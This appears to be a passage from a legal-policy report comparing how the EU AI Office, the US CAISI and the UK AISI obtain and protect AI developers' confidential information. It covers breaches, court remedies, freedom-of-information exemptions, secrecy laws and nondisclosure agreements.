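None of these procedures protect information from hackers. CERT-EU's *European Commission cloud breach* (2026) describes the best-documented recent case. On 19 March 2026, attackers obtained a digital key to one of the Commission's accounts with Amazon's cloud service. The Commission had installed a compromised version of Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws, through a normal update. Its security team noticed unusual activity five days after the attackers obtained the key.

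The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the system that hosts the Commission's public websites. ShinyHunters, a group that extorts money by threatening to publish stolen data, put the material online on 28 March. CERT-EU found names, email addresses and almost 52,000 files of outgoing email, most of them automatic notices with little content. The breach may have affected 42 of the Commission's internal users and at least 29 other EU bodies.

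The Commission said that its internal systems were unaffected. CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into the Commission's other cloud accounts, although the stolen key could have let them do so. That possibility is relevant to AI companies because the AI Office is buying cloud support for testing models. The breach came months after another incident that may have exposed staff details, according to Bloomberg's *European Commission's Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026).

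A second major attack followed in the autumn. Kovacs (2026), in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*, reported that the Commission detected an AI-assisted attack in October and later found that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, its online training site. This time the effects seem to have reached internal systems. Lyon (2026), in *LIVE*, citing Politico, described ten days of disruption to the Commission's staff portal and medical claims system. Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) called the attack "ongoing" on 23 November.

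As far as is publicly known, neither attack exposed documents that AI providers had sent to the AI Office. This is only partly reassuring, because the investigation of the second attack was still recent in early December. A spy could use even a list of names and addresses to send AI Office staff a convincing false message.

### Going to court before the release

A provider's best remedy is to stop a disclosure before it happens. The leading case is *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (53/85), decided in 1986. ECS, a small British company, had complained that the chemicals group AKZO was trying to drive it out of business. The Commission gave ECS some documents that AKZO said were confidential, before AKZO could go to court. The Court of Justice annulled the decision to hand them over, but ECS had already read them. The Court held that before disclosing documents, the Commission must hear the company,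 adopt a reasoned decision, and leave time for a legal challenge.

The one-week periods in the procedural regulation apply this rule. For public requests, the Commission must wait at least ten working days after a provider acknowledges its notice before disclosing the information, and must explain how to challenge the decision. This waiting period applies only if the provider has explicitly objected, so a company that ignores the initial consultation may be unable to go to court in time.

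The provider must ask the General Court to annul the decision and, separately, to suspend it in the meantime. It has just over two months to apply for annulment, but the request for suspension is urgent. The court's president can briefly freeze a disclosure before hearing from the Commission, so even one week is workable for a provider with lawyers ready. To keep the suspension, the provider must show that it has an arguable case, that disclosure would cause serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh those in favour of release.

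Courts do not usually regard financial loss as irreparable, since money can compensate for it. In *Commission v Pilkington Group* (2013), however, the vice-president of the Court of Justice upheld a freeze on publishing customer and pricing details from a car glass cartel case. Once the details were public, nobody could identify everyone who had read them, so the company's loss might be impossible to calculate. A provider could use this argument against a public release of its training methods, but it would be less persuasive against disclosure to a confidentiality ring of six named lawyers and experts.

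### Compensation afterwards

If the secret has already been disclosed, the provider can sue the EU for damages, normally within five years. It must prove that the Commission committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect the provider, that the provider suffered actual loss, and that the breach directly caused the loss.

After a hack, it would be difficult for a provider to prove that the Commission's security was inadequate, that the leaked document came from the Commission, and how much money it lost as a result. A successful attack does not prove that security was inadequate, and the same document may also have been on the provider's own servers and those of an outside tester. To prove its loss, the provider would have to estimate how much it would have earned if a rival had taken a year longer to catch up.

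An award of damages would not make the information secret again. Trade secret law protects information only while it remains secret, and a court order against a thief does little about copies in countries where the order has no force. A leak may also harm others. If the banking report leaked, damages paid to its author would not help a bank that lost money to criminals who had read it.

The best-known successful claim came from Stanley Adams. In 1973, while a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, he gave the Commission documents about the company's unlawful dealings in vitamins. Officials later passed copies to the company, which helped it identify him. Swiss police arrested him when he returned to Switzerland at the end of 1974, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody.

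In *Adams v Commission* (145/83), the Court of Justice held in 1985 that the Commission owed Adams a duty of confidentiality and was liable for not warning him when it knew that Roche was considering criminal action. But the Court halved his damages because he had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him, had left it no address, and had gone back to Switzerland without asking about the risk. A provider that never marked its secrets or explained why they were sensitive could expect the Commission to argue that the provider was also partly at fault.

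## How the US institute obtains and protects information

Because CAISI tests models only by agreement, a developer can ask for a promise of confidentiality before sharing anything. US secrecy and disclosure laws add some protection.

### Agreements with five developers

The centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Five developers, not including Meta, were then publicly known to have agreements.

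The May agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Such versions are among the riskiest things a company can share. American testers may get them with the developer's consent, but the European Commission would have to argue for access because it left them out of its procedural regulation.

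NIST announced the agreements without publishing their text. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also did not provide for public transparency about testing. Outsiders cannot tell who else in government may read a company's files, when the centre must delete them, or whether a company can correct a report before others see it.

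### Previews of new models under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for previews of new models. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model", a label that depends on classified tests of hacking ability. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access to it.

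The 30 days end with the model's release to those trusted partners, not to the public. The government could therefore have a model well over a month before ordinary customers do, at a time when a leak would be most useful to a rival.

The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work on previews and need only consult the Commerce Department, through the head of NIST. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models the label covers. A developer that has dealt only with CAISI's scientists may find that several other agencies now want access to the same model.

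Those agencies are not equally able to protect the information. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described the cybersecurity agency as "in tatters" after the administration cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models.

Access under the order is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A limit on use would be valuable because Article 78 of the EU's AI Act does not expressly include one. But under section 5(c), no one can enforce the order against the government in court. A company that wants to rely on these protections needs them in a contract.

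### The August framework and the September accord

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Officials then went over the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions as saying that only participating companies would see it.

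It is therefore mostly unknown what the framework adds to the order, though it presumably spells out the confidentiality terms. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported one exemption, for lower-cost "open" models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked among other things who has access to the framework and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

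The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September, concerns what companies do internally. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

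Published accounts of the accord do not describe any duty to send documents to CAISSI. The accord affects access to information indirectly, because auditors will write reports on how well each company controls its models. Officials can then ask for those reports, and a congressional committee can subpoena them.

### Whether a developer can refuse

A developer can decline to preview a model without violating the order. Under section 3(c), the order's section on new models cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit. By contrast, President Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national security, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office.

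The accord has no legal penalty either. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quoted the phrase "morally binding" from the signing. A company that breaks a public promise could still face action under consumer protection law if a regulator thinks the promise misled customers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, recommended that companies think carefully before making voluntary commitments and check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

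In practice, companies may be less free to refuse than they seem. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led it to suspend worldwide public access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within 90 minutes. Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for the framework's release, states in its *Complaint* (2026) that the government had never before used this export control authority to control access to an AI model. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

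Neither the complaint nor the Congressional Research Service links the directive to a refusal to share information, but the Service suggested that Congress consider how the episode affects companies' compliance with the order. A developer deciding whether to turn down a "voluntary" preview knows that the same government can take its product off the market in an afternoon. That power gives developers a reason to cooperate, but its use is much less predictable than the fines in the AI Act, and it gives CAISI no right to any particular document.

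### What a promise of secrecy can do

A nondisclosure clause in a developer's agreement with the institute is the most adaptable protection. It can name the people who may see the model, require tests to run on the developer's computers, and set a date for deleting the results. It can also cover information that no general law mentions, such as the wording of the developer's own safety tests.

Which agencies a confidentiality promise binds depends on who signed it. If the promise comes from NIST alone, a company may have difficulty holding the NSA to it. If it comes from the United States as a whole, every agency that receives the company's information should respect it. The agreements are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which form they take.

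The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law on public requests for federal records, applies regardless of what the contract says. A promise of confidentiality in the contract still helps protect a company's information under FOIA, because it is evidence that the company provided it in confidence.

### The law on cooperative research

Section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code allows a federal laboratory to make a cooperative research and development agreement with a company. Each side contributes staff, equipment or other resources to a specified project, and the government does not pay the company. If CAISI's agreements are of this kind, developers get two protections.

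The section forbids disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the laboratory obtains from the company during the work. The laboratory's director may also protect information that the project itself produces, if it would have been a trade secret had it come from the company. This protection is optional, can last up to five years, and can include an exemption from FOIA. It could cover CAISI's own test results.

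It is unclear whether the section applies to the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST described these as memoranda of understanding, which are looser than the cooperative research agreements it used for the consortium of companies and universities set up alongside the institute that year. A court would not rely on the title alone, but would look at what each side agreed to contribute and whether they had defined a research project. Lending a model to government scientists for a planned series of tests could well qualify. A developer would be unwise to leave this to a judge, because one sentence in the agreement could invoke the section.

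### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18, makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations without legal authority. Offenders must be removed from their jobs and can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. Unlike the cooperative research law, the act applies whatever kind of agreement the company has, and even if it has none.

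The Act covers federal officers and employees and a few other groups, but not most contractors. Staff at a contractor such as SecureBio would therefore be bound to secrecy mainly by their contracts. The Act also does not punish honest carelessness. In *United States v. Wallington* (1989), a federal appeals court held that the person disclosing information must at least know that official policy forbids the disclosure, so an employee who left a laptop on a train would probably not commit a crime. Prosecutions are rare, and only the Justice Department can bring them.

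The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the Trade Secrets Act gives companies no right to sue to enforce it. Chrysler had tried to stop a defence agency from releasing reports on the carmaker's hiring of women and minorities, which it had filed as a government contractor. The Court also held that FOIA's exemptions permit an agency to withhold records but do not require it to, so Chrysler could not use an exemption to force the agency to keep the reports secret.

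But the Court left companies able to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act lets a court set aside an agency decision that is "not in accordance with law", and a decision to release what the Trade Secrets Act protects would be unlawful. Lawyers call this a "reverse-FOIA" suit because the company sues to keep a record secret. It works only against a decision to disclose, so a company cannot use it to challenge a leak.

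### Exemption 4 and notice to the company

Exemption 4 of FOIA covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government has obtained "from a person", which includes a company. For 45 years, courts generally asked whether disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

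Under *Argus Leader*, information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. For the imaginary report on flaws in banking software, the developer would have to show that it shares such reports with only a few people, and it could cite its agreement with CAISI as the assurance. It would not have to predict how a rival might use the report. In Europe, the drug company PTC Therapeutics lost its case because it did not give that kind of explanation.

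In *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4. An official who released a document covered by Exemption 4 would therefore usually commit a crime, unless another law authorised the release.

Exemption 4 is weaker for results that CAISI produces itself, because the centre did not obtain them from anyone else. The centre can still withhold passages that would reveal the developer's information. To withhold the rest, it would need the five-year protection for cooperative research or another exemption, such as the one for classified information.

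An agency must normally notify a company before releasing information that the company has marked as confidential. Executive Order 12600 of 1987 requires the agency to give the company a reasonable time to object. If the agency rejects the objections, it must explain why and wait a specified number of days before disclosure, which gives the company time to sue to block the release (a "reverse-FOIA" suit). The order requires notice only to whoever submitted the information, so a developer may not be told about a request for CAISI's own report on its model.

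Some information about software flaws is better protected. Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE, and the banking report might well belong there. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires the government to withhold from the public the threat information and defensive measures that companies share under it. These protections are temporary. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, they lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress had since extended them twice, most recently until 30 September 2026.

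### Congress and other agencies

FOIA does not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress. If a committee asks for a developer's file, the institute cannot use Exemption 4 to refuse, and Order 12600 gives the developer no right to advance notice. In *Exxon v. FTC* (1978), oil companies tried to stop a regulator from passing their trade secrets to Congress. The appeals court refused, assuming that committees would handle them responsibly. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in a debate or hearing, even if they read a secret aloud.

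A congressional committee could request a company's file from CAISI and find out what the company had told government testers before questioning its executives. After the midterm elections of November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told AI companies to expect more congressional oversight and inquiries early in the new Congress, and to review their past dealings with government. Those dealings include whatever they gave CAISI.

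Sharing between agencies is harder to assess. The Trade Secrets Act punishes disclosure not authorised by law, but officials can often claim authority to pass information to colleagues who need it for their work. If a developer lets NIST scientists study a failed safety test, the results might reach a consumer protection lawyer at another agency. Developers who fear this will share less, so a clause limiting use of the information to testing would benefit both CAISI and the companies.

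### After a leak

A company whose secrets have already leaked has few good options. It could sue the United States for breach of contract, but the Court of Federal Claims would have to accept that the agreement was a contract entitling the company to money, and an unpaid research agreement may not qualify. It could also sue for negligence, but federal law allows such claims only where a private person would be liable, and it excludes many decisions that involve official judgement, possibly including how much to spend on security.

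The most promising precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned research data that Monsanto had given to a pesticide regulator. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. If the government explicitly guaranteed secrecy and then disclosed the data, it might owe compensation for taking that property. Under this decision, a written promise of secrecy from CAISI gives a company more protection than a general hope of discretion. The decision would not obviously help after a hack, because a thief rather than the government would have taken the secret.

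### The lawsuit over the unpublished framework

The dispute over the August framework shows how these laws work when someone requests AI records. On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, participants, terms of participation and legal authority. On 1 September it sued all four bodies, but not NIST or CAISI, in the federal court in Washington.

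The group said it was not seeking classified information or the secret hacking benchmarks. It argued that "Congress cannot meaningfully oversee programs" whose terms it has not seen, and that companies outside the process cannot know why the government excluded them. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from both sides of politics had also asked for publication.

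The science office quickly released a first set of 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In a joint report filed with the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* called this an agreement and reported that the administration later declined to produce the key documents despite it. An agency that agrees to process a request can normally still claim exemptions, so the refusal did not necessarily break the agreement.

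In a letter of 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. Bot Mutiny, a small news site that reviewed the letter and its index, lists the records in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) as follows.

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another law), 5 (privileged internal documents) |
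| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

The use of Exemption 1 to withhold the framework is surprising, because the exemption covers only properly classified information and Axios had quoted a White House official in August who described the framework as unclassified. Both positions could still be correct, because the government may classify a document after someone requests it if a senior official takes personal responsibility. A judge could reasonably ask when the government classified the framework, but American courts usually defer to the government on what would endanger national security.

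The other two grounds for withholding the framework look weaker. For Exemption 3, the government relied on the 2015 cybersecurity law, which mainly protects threat information that companies share with the government, not rules that officials write for companies. Exemption 5 protects internal discussion before a decision, so it fits the draft order much better than the framework, which was final and which officials had already gone over with companies outside government.

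The government has a good argument for withholding the names of trusted partners under Exemption 4. It told Protect Democracy that it had derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. Companies often keep such lists private, and if the government promised to keep them private too, Exemption 4 would probably cover them under *Argus Leader*. Protect Democracy could reply that the final selection was the government's own decision, not information "obtained from a person".

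Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November. The case is encouraging for developers in the programme, since the government is defending the confidentiality of even their customers' names. It is less encouraging for a start-up considering whether to join, which may not be able to read the confidentiality terms before it enters the process. The public is worse off still, because outsiders cannot check whether the government picks trusted partners on merit or as a favour. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that NIST publish the criteria for choosing these partners, which would help without exposing anyone's secrets.

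### Unpublished research and the White House

CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November. It had earlier published assessments of models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It may still be testing models, and developers may welcome the lower risk of having their models' weaknesses published. But a company whose model did well can no longer cite a government report as proof.

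The public loses more because the agreements and the framework are both secret, which made the centre's reports the best evidence of what its testing found. Anyone who now requests an unpublished report under FOIA may wait months or years, and the developer's confidentiality claims will be only one obstacle.

CAISI reports informally to a White House office, as PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) also described, and this makes confidentiality harder to guarantee. White House employees are generally subject to the Trade Secrets Act, but a nondisclosure agreement with NIST may not name them, and informal reporting is less likely to leave a record of what they saw. A developer could ask CAISI to list in the agreement every office that may receive its results.

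Whether the public can request records under FOIA depends on which office holds them. The science office and the National Cyber Director's office are both subject to FOIA, as Protect Democracy notes in its complaint. Courts have held that the law does not cover the president's closest advisers or the staff of the National Security Council, whose records generally stay closed to public requests until five years after the president leaves office. If CAISI emails a test report to one of those advisers, the public can still request CAISI's own copy, but there may be no document to request if an official only describes the results in a meeting.

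## How the UK institute obtains and protects information

AISI cannot compel developers to share anything, but it had tested more than 30 models by late April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). In September, at least one company temporarily stopped sharing new models.

### Three memoranda without legal force

The UK government agreed public memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. All three cover security and much else, such as the use of AI in public services. On security, Anthropic agreed to work with AISI on research into what models can do and the risks they pose. OpenAI planned to share more technical information with the institute. Google DeepMind's partnership with AISI includes access to the company's models and data for joint research.

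The memoranda are not legally binding, so AISI could not sue a company that stopped sharing information, although the company would be breaking a public promise. The memoranda set out shared aims rather than detailed rules on secrecy, such as who may read a file, where a test runs and when AISI deletes the results. Those details belong in separate agreements, and the government has not published its working terms with developers.

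Companies benefit from letting AISI test their models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The testing can alert developers to weaknesses before criminals exploit them, and few private firms can match AISI's knowledge of national security.

Ministers have relied on this voluntary exchange. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but that AISI already received recent models before release. Within three months, there was doubt about whether AISI was getting this early access.

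### The interruption of September 2026

On 24 September, the news site Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI could in theory still have tested each model before release, but only if the Americans finished early enough.

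Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a group of US organisations. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model to AISI.

The White House then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, before the Straits Times carried a Reuters account of it, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

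Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The actual gap was probably longer, at least for Anthropic's models, because the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico published its story.

The minister gave a more positive account. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government had worked with the developers and the United States "to retain access", and that AISI was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. But Gemini is a Google model, and Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the White House request. The statement is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that those two companies had resumed sharing.

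A binding contract might have given AISI some limited help. English courts generally will not enforce a promise to do something in another country that is illegal there, so AISI could not have insisted on receiving a model from California if the US government had formally banned its export. But a White House request is not a law, and a company with a contractual duty to share would have needed a stronger justification for refusing. Anthropic still had good reason to take even a request seriously after the export control directive of June 2026.

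### Confidentiality with or without a contract

As in the United States, a nondisclosure agreement gives a developer the clearest protection. A developer that signed one before July 2026 should check how it applies now that AISI has moved to the Cabinet Office. If the agreement names officials of AISI's former department, the developer may want to settle which Cabinet Office officials can read its files.

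English law also protects secrets without a contract, through a duty of confidence that judges developed case by case. In *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers)* (1968), an inventor had shown a manufacturer his design for a moped engine during business talks that later collapsed. The judge set out three conditions for a claim. The information must be confidential in nature, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that imply a duty to keep it secret, and the recipient must have used it without permission, normally to the owner's detriment. (Coco did not get the injunction he wanted, because he had not shown clearly enough that his ideas were confidential.)

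A developer that sends AISI a report marked "confidential" for a safety test should easily meet the second condition. A memorandum that does not entitle AISI to the report can still help the developer protect it, because the memorandum is evidence of why the developer shared it.

The duty also limits what officials may do with information inside government. In *Ingenious Media* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a senior tax official had acted unlawfully by telling two journalists, off the record, what he thought of a company that promoted film investment schemes. The court affirmed that a public body that receives confidential information in the course of its public duties must generally not use it for other purposes. A developer could rely on this if AISI passed the results of a failed safety test to a department that was deciding whether to buy the model. A contractual limit would be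 safer, because it is arguable whether helping another part of government counts as an "other purpose".

The Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018 add less than their title suggests, because whether someone has acted unlawfully still depends largely on the law of confidence. The regulations implemented the EU's Trade Secrets Directive before Britain left the EU, and they remain in force. They use the directive's definition of a trade secret and let a court restrict who may see the secret during a case, so that a company need not reveal it to defend it.

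The duty of confidence has an exception for disclosures in the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because drivers risked wrongful conviction. A court might also allow publication of a leaked AISI report showing that a popular medical chatbot gave dangerous advice, but probably not of a leaked description of how its developer trained it.

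Developers have weaker remedies against the government than against a private firm. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, a court hearing an ordinary civil claim in England cannot issue an injunction against the Crown, although it can declare the parties' rights. To stop a department from releasing a secret, a developer would normally seek judicial review, a procedure for challenging public bodies' decisions in which courts can issue injunctions against ministers.

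A hack is even harder to address. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a customer sued an electronics retailer after attackers stole personal data from its systems. The High Court dismissed his claim for breach of confidence because the retailer had not itself disclosed or misused the data. On that reasoning, a developer whose files were stolen from AISI could not rely on breach of confidence and would need a contract that required adequate security.

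The risk is real. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, and a review of cyber defences across all departments. Two pilot programmes in 2026 used AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments, according to Narayan. It is good that officials found these flaws, but a hostile state might have found many of them first.

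Leaving everything with the developer might be no safer. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, Butcher reported. AISI can still avoid adding to the risk in most tests by working on the developer's machines.

### When a leak is a crime

The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to AISI's staff, who are civil servants, and to government contractors. It protects specific categories of information, and those most relevant to AISI are security and intelligence, defence, international relations, and information that could help someone commit a crime. It does not protect official information in general, or commercial secrets as such.

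An AISI employee who gave a developer's source code to a rival would therefore probably not break this law, however much it damaged the company. An employee who leaked the imaginary report on flaws in banking software might well break it, because criminals could use the report to rob a bank. The Act also covers confidential information from another state if releasing it would damage British interests abroad. This could include test results that the US centre shared with AISI.

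The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed in *R v Shayler* (2002) that the Act has no public-interest defence. The case concerned a former intelligence officer who had gone to the press. British employment law protects many workers who reveal wrongdoing, but not if the disclosure is itself a crime. A worried AISI scientist would need to use an official channel or get permission first.

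Carelessness with protected documents can also be an offence. In 2008, an official at the Cabinet Office, now AISI's host, left secret intelligence papers on a train, pleaded guilty under the Act and was fined £2,500. If an employee made the same mistake with a purely commercial document, their manager would deal with it instead of the courts.

The National Security Act 2023 partly fills the gap for commercial secrets. It makes it a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to obtain or disclose a trade secret without authority if the person acts for or on behalf of a foreign power or intends to benefit one. This would cover an AISI employee who copied model weights for a foreign intelligence service, but not one who took them to a new job at an ordinary private competitor. In that case, the developer would depend on the civil courts.

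### Requests from the public and Parliament

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone in the world can ask the Cabinet Office for AISI's records without giving a reason. The department must normally answer within 20 working days, but it can take longer to weigh the public interest. The Act covers AISI because it is part of a department. Parliament could have exempted it, as it did the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government body that funds high-risk research.

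Two exemptions matter most for developers' documents. Section 41 covers information that a public body obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over. Section 43 covers trade secrets and other information whose release would harm, or would be likely to harm, someone's commercial interests.

Under section 43's public-interest test, the department must disclose information even if release would harm the developer, unless the public interest in secrecy is greater. Section 41 has no such test and is therefore "absolute", but the public interest still counts indirectly. A court would not hold the government liable for a disclosure that was justified in the public interest, so section 41 would not apply to it. Unlike section 43, though, the law of confidence assumes that a secret should stay secret unless there is a good reason to reveal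 it.

For the banking report, the Cabinet Office would probably rely on section 41. A journalist could argue that bank customers deserve to know about the flaws. The department could reply that it had warned the banks privately, and that publishing the report would help thieves before the banks had fixed their software.

Section 41, like Exemption 4 in the United States, gives little protection to results that the government produced itself. The table lists the most likely ground for refusing to disclose different kinds of document.

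| Document | Likely exemption | Separate public-interest test? |
|---|---|---|
| A report that the developer wrote | Section 41, confidence | No |
| Results of AISI's own tests | Section 43, commercial interests, or section 24, national security | Yes |
| Unfinished research that AISI plans to publish | Section 22A, research | Yes |
| AISI's contract with a developer | Section 43, commercial interests | Yes |
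| Material from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Section 23, security bodies | No |

A confidentiality clause does not necessarily keep a company's whole agreement with a public body secret. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a journalist had asked for the terms on which the airline Ryanair used a council-owned airport. The tribunal held that the council had not "obtained" the agreed terms from Ryanair, because both sides had negotiated them. Section 41 therefore did not apply. The tribunal also refused to guess how disclosure might harm Ryanair, which had given no evidence, and ordered the council to release the information.

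Someone who asked for AISI's agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic could use the same argument. The Cabinet Office would have a good case for withholding a technical annex describing an unreleased model, because that information would have come from the developer. It would have a weaker case for withholding the clause that says when AISI must delete its test results. Publishing that clause would do little commercial harm and would let the public judge how carefully the government treats the material. No leading case has yet applied these rules to AISI's files.

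The procedure itself gives the developer little protection. The official code of practice encourages departments to consult a company before they release its information, but the Act gives the company no right to notice. An applicant who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, who oversees the Act, and then appeal to a tribunal. A company that objects to disclosure has no similar right to complain and must go to the High Court, if it finds out in time. A clause requiring AISI to notify the developer of every request and allow it several days to respond would be useful and take little effort.

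Information could also be disclosed through Parliament. The House of Commons can vote to demand papers from ministers, and the law protects its members from lawsuits over what they say or publish in its proceedings. In November 2018, a Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents from the founder of another technology company while he was visiting London. A California court had sealed the documents, but the committee published about 250 pages of them a few weeks later. A nondisclosure agreement with AISI would not prevent MPs from obtaining and publishing an AI company's papers in the same way.

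### An amendment that could reach AI developers

In October 2026, the government used the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to propose its first legal power to inspect AI developers. The bill mainly tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It also covers data centres and companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and requires all of these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

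On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could address AI-related cyberattacks and loss of control, for instance by having organisations report near misses. A week later, the government tabled an amendment that Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

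In a critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interpreted the clause much more broadly. According to Smith, it would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require them to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause so late that Parliament had little chance to examine it.

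The power would apply to foreign developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, or built on one with open weights, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier" under the bill. Under the version introduced in 2025, a regulator could designate a supplier only if a security incident affecting it could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. Designation would therefore be unlikely for a developer whose chatbot drafts letters for a water company, but much more likely for one whose agents control the company's pumps.

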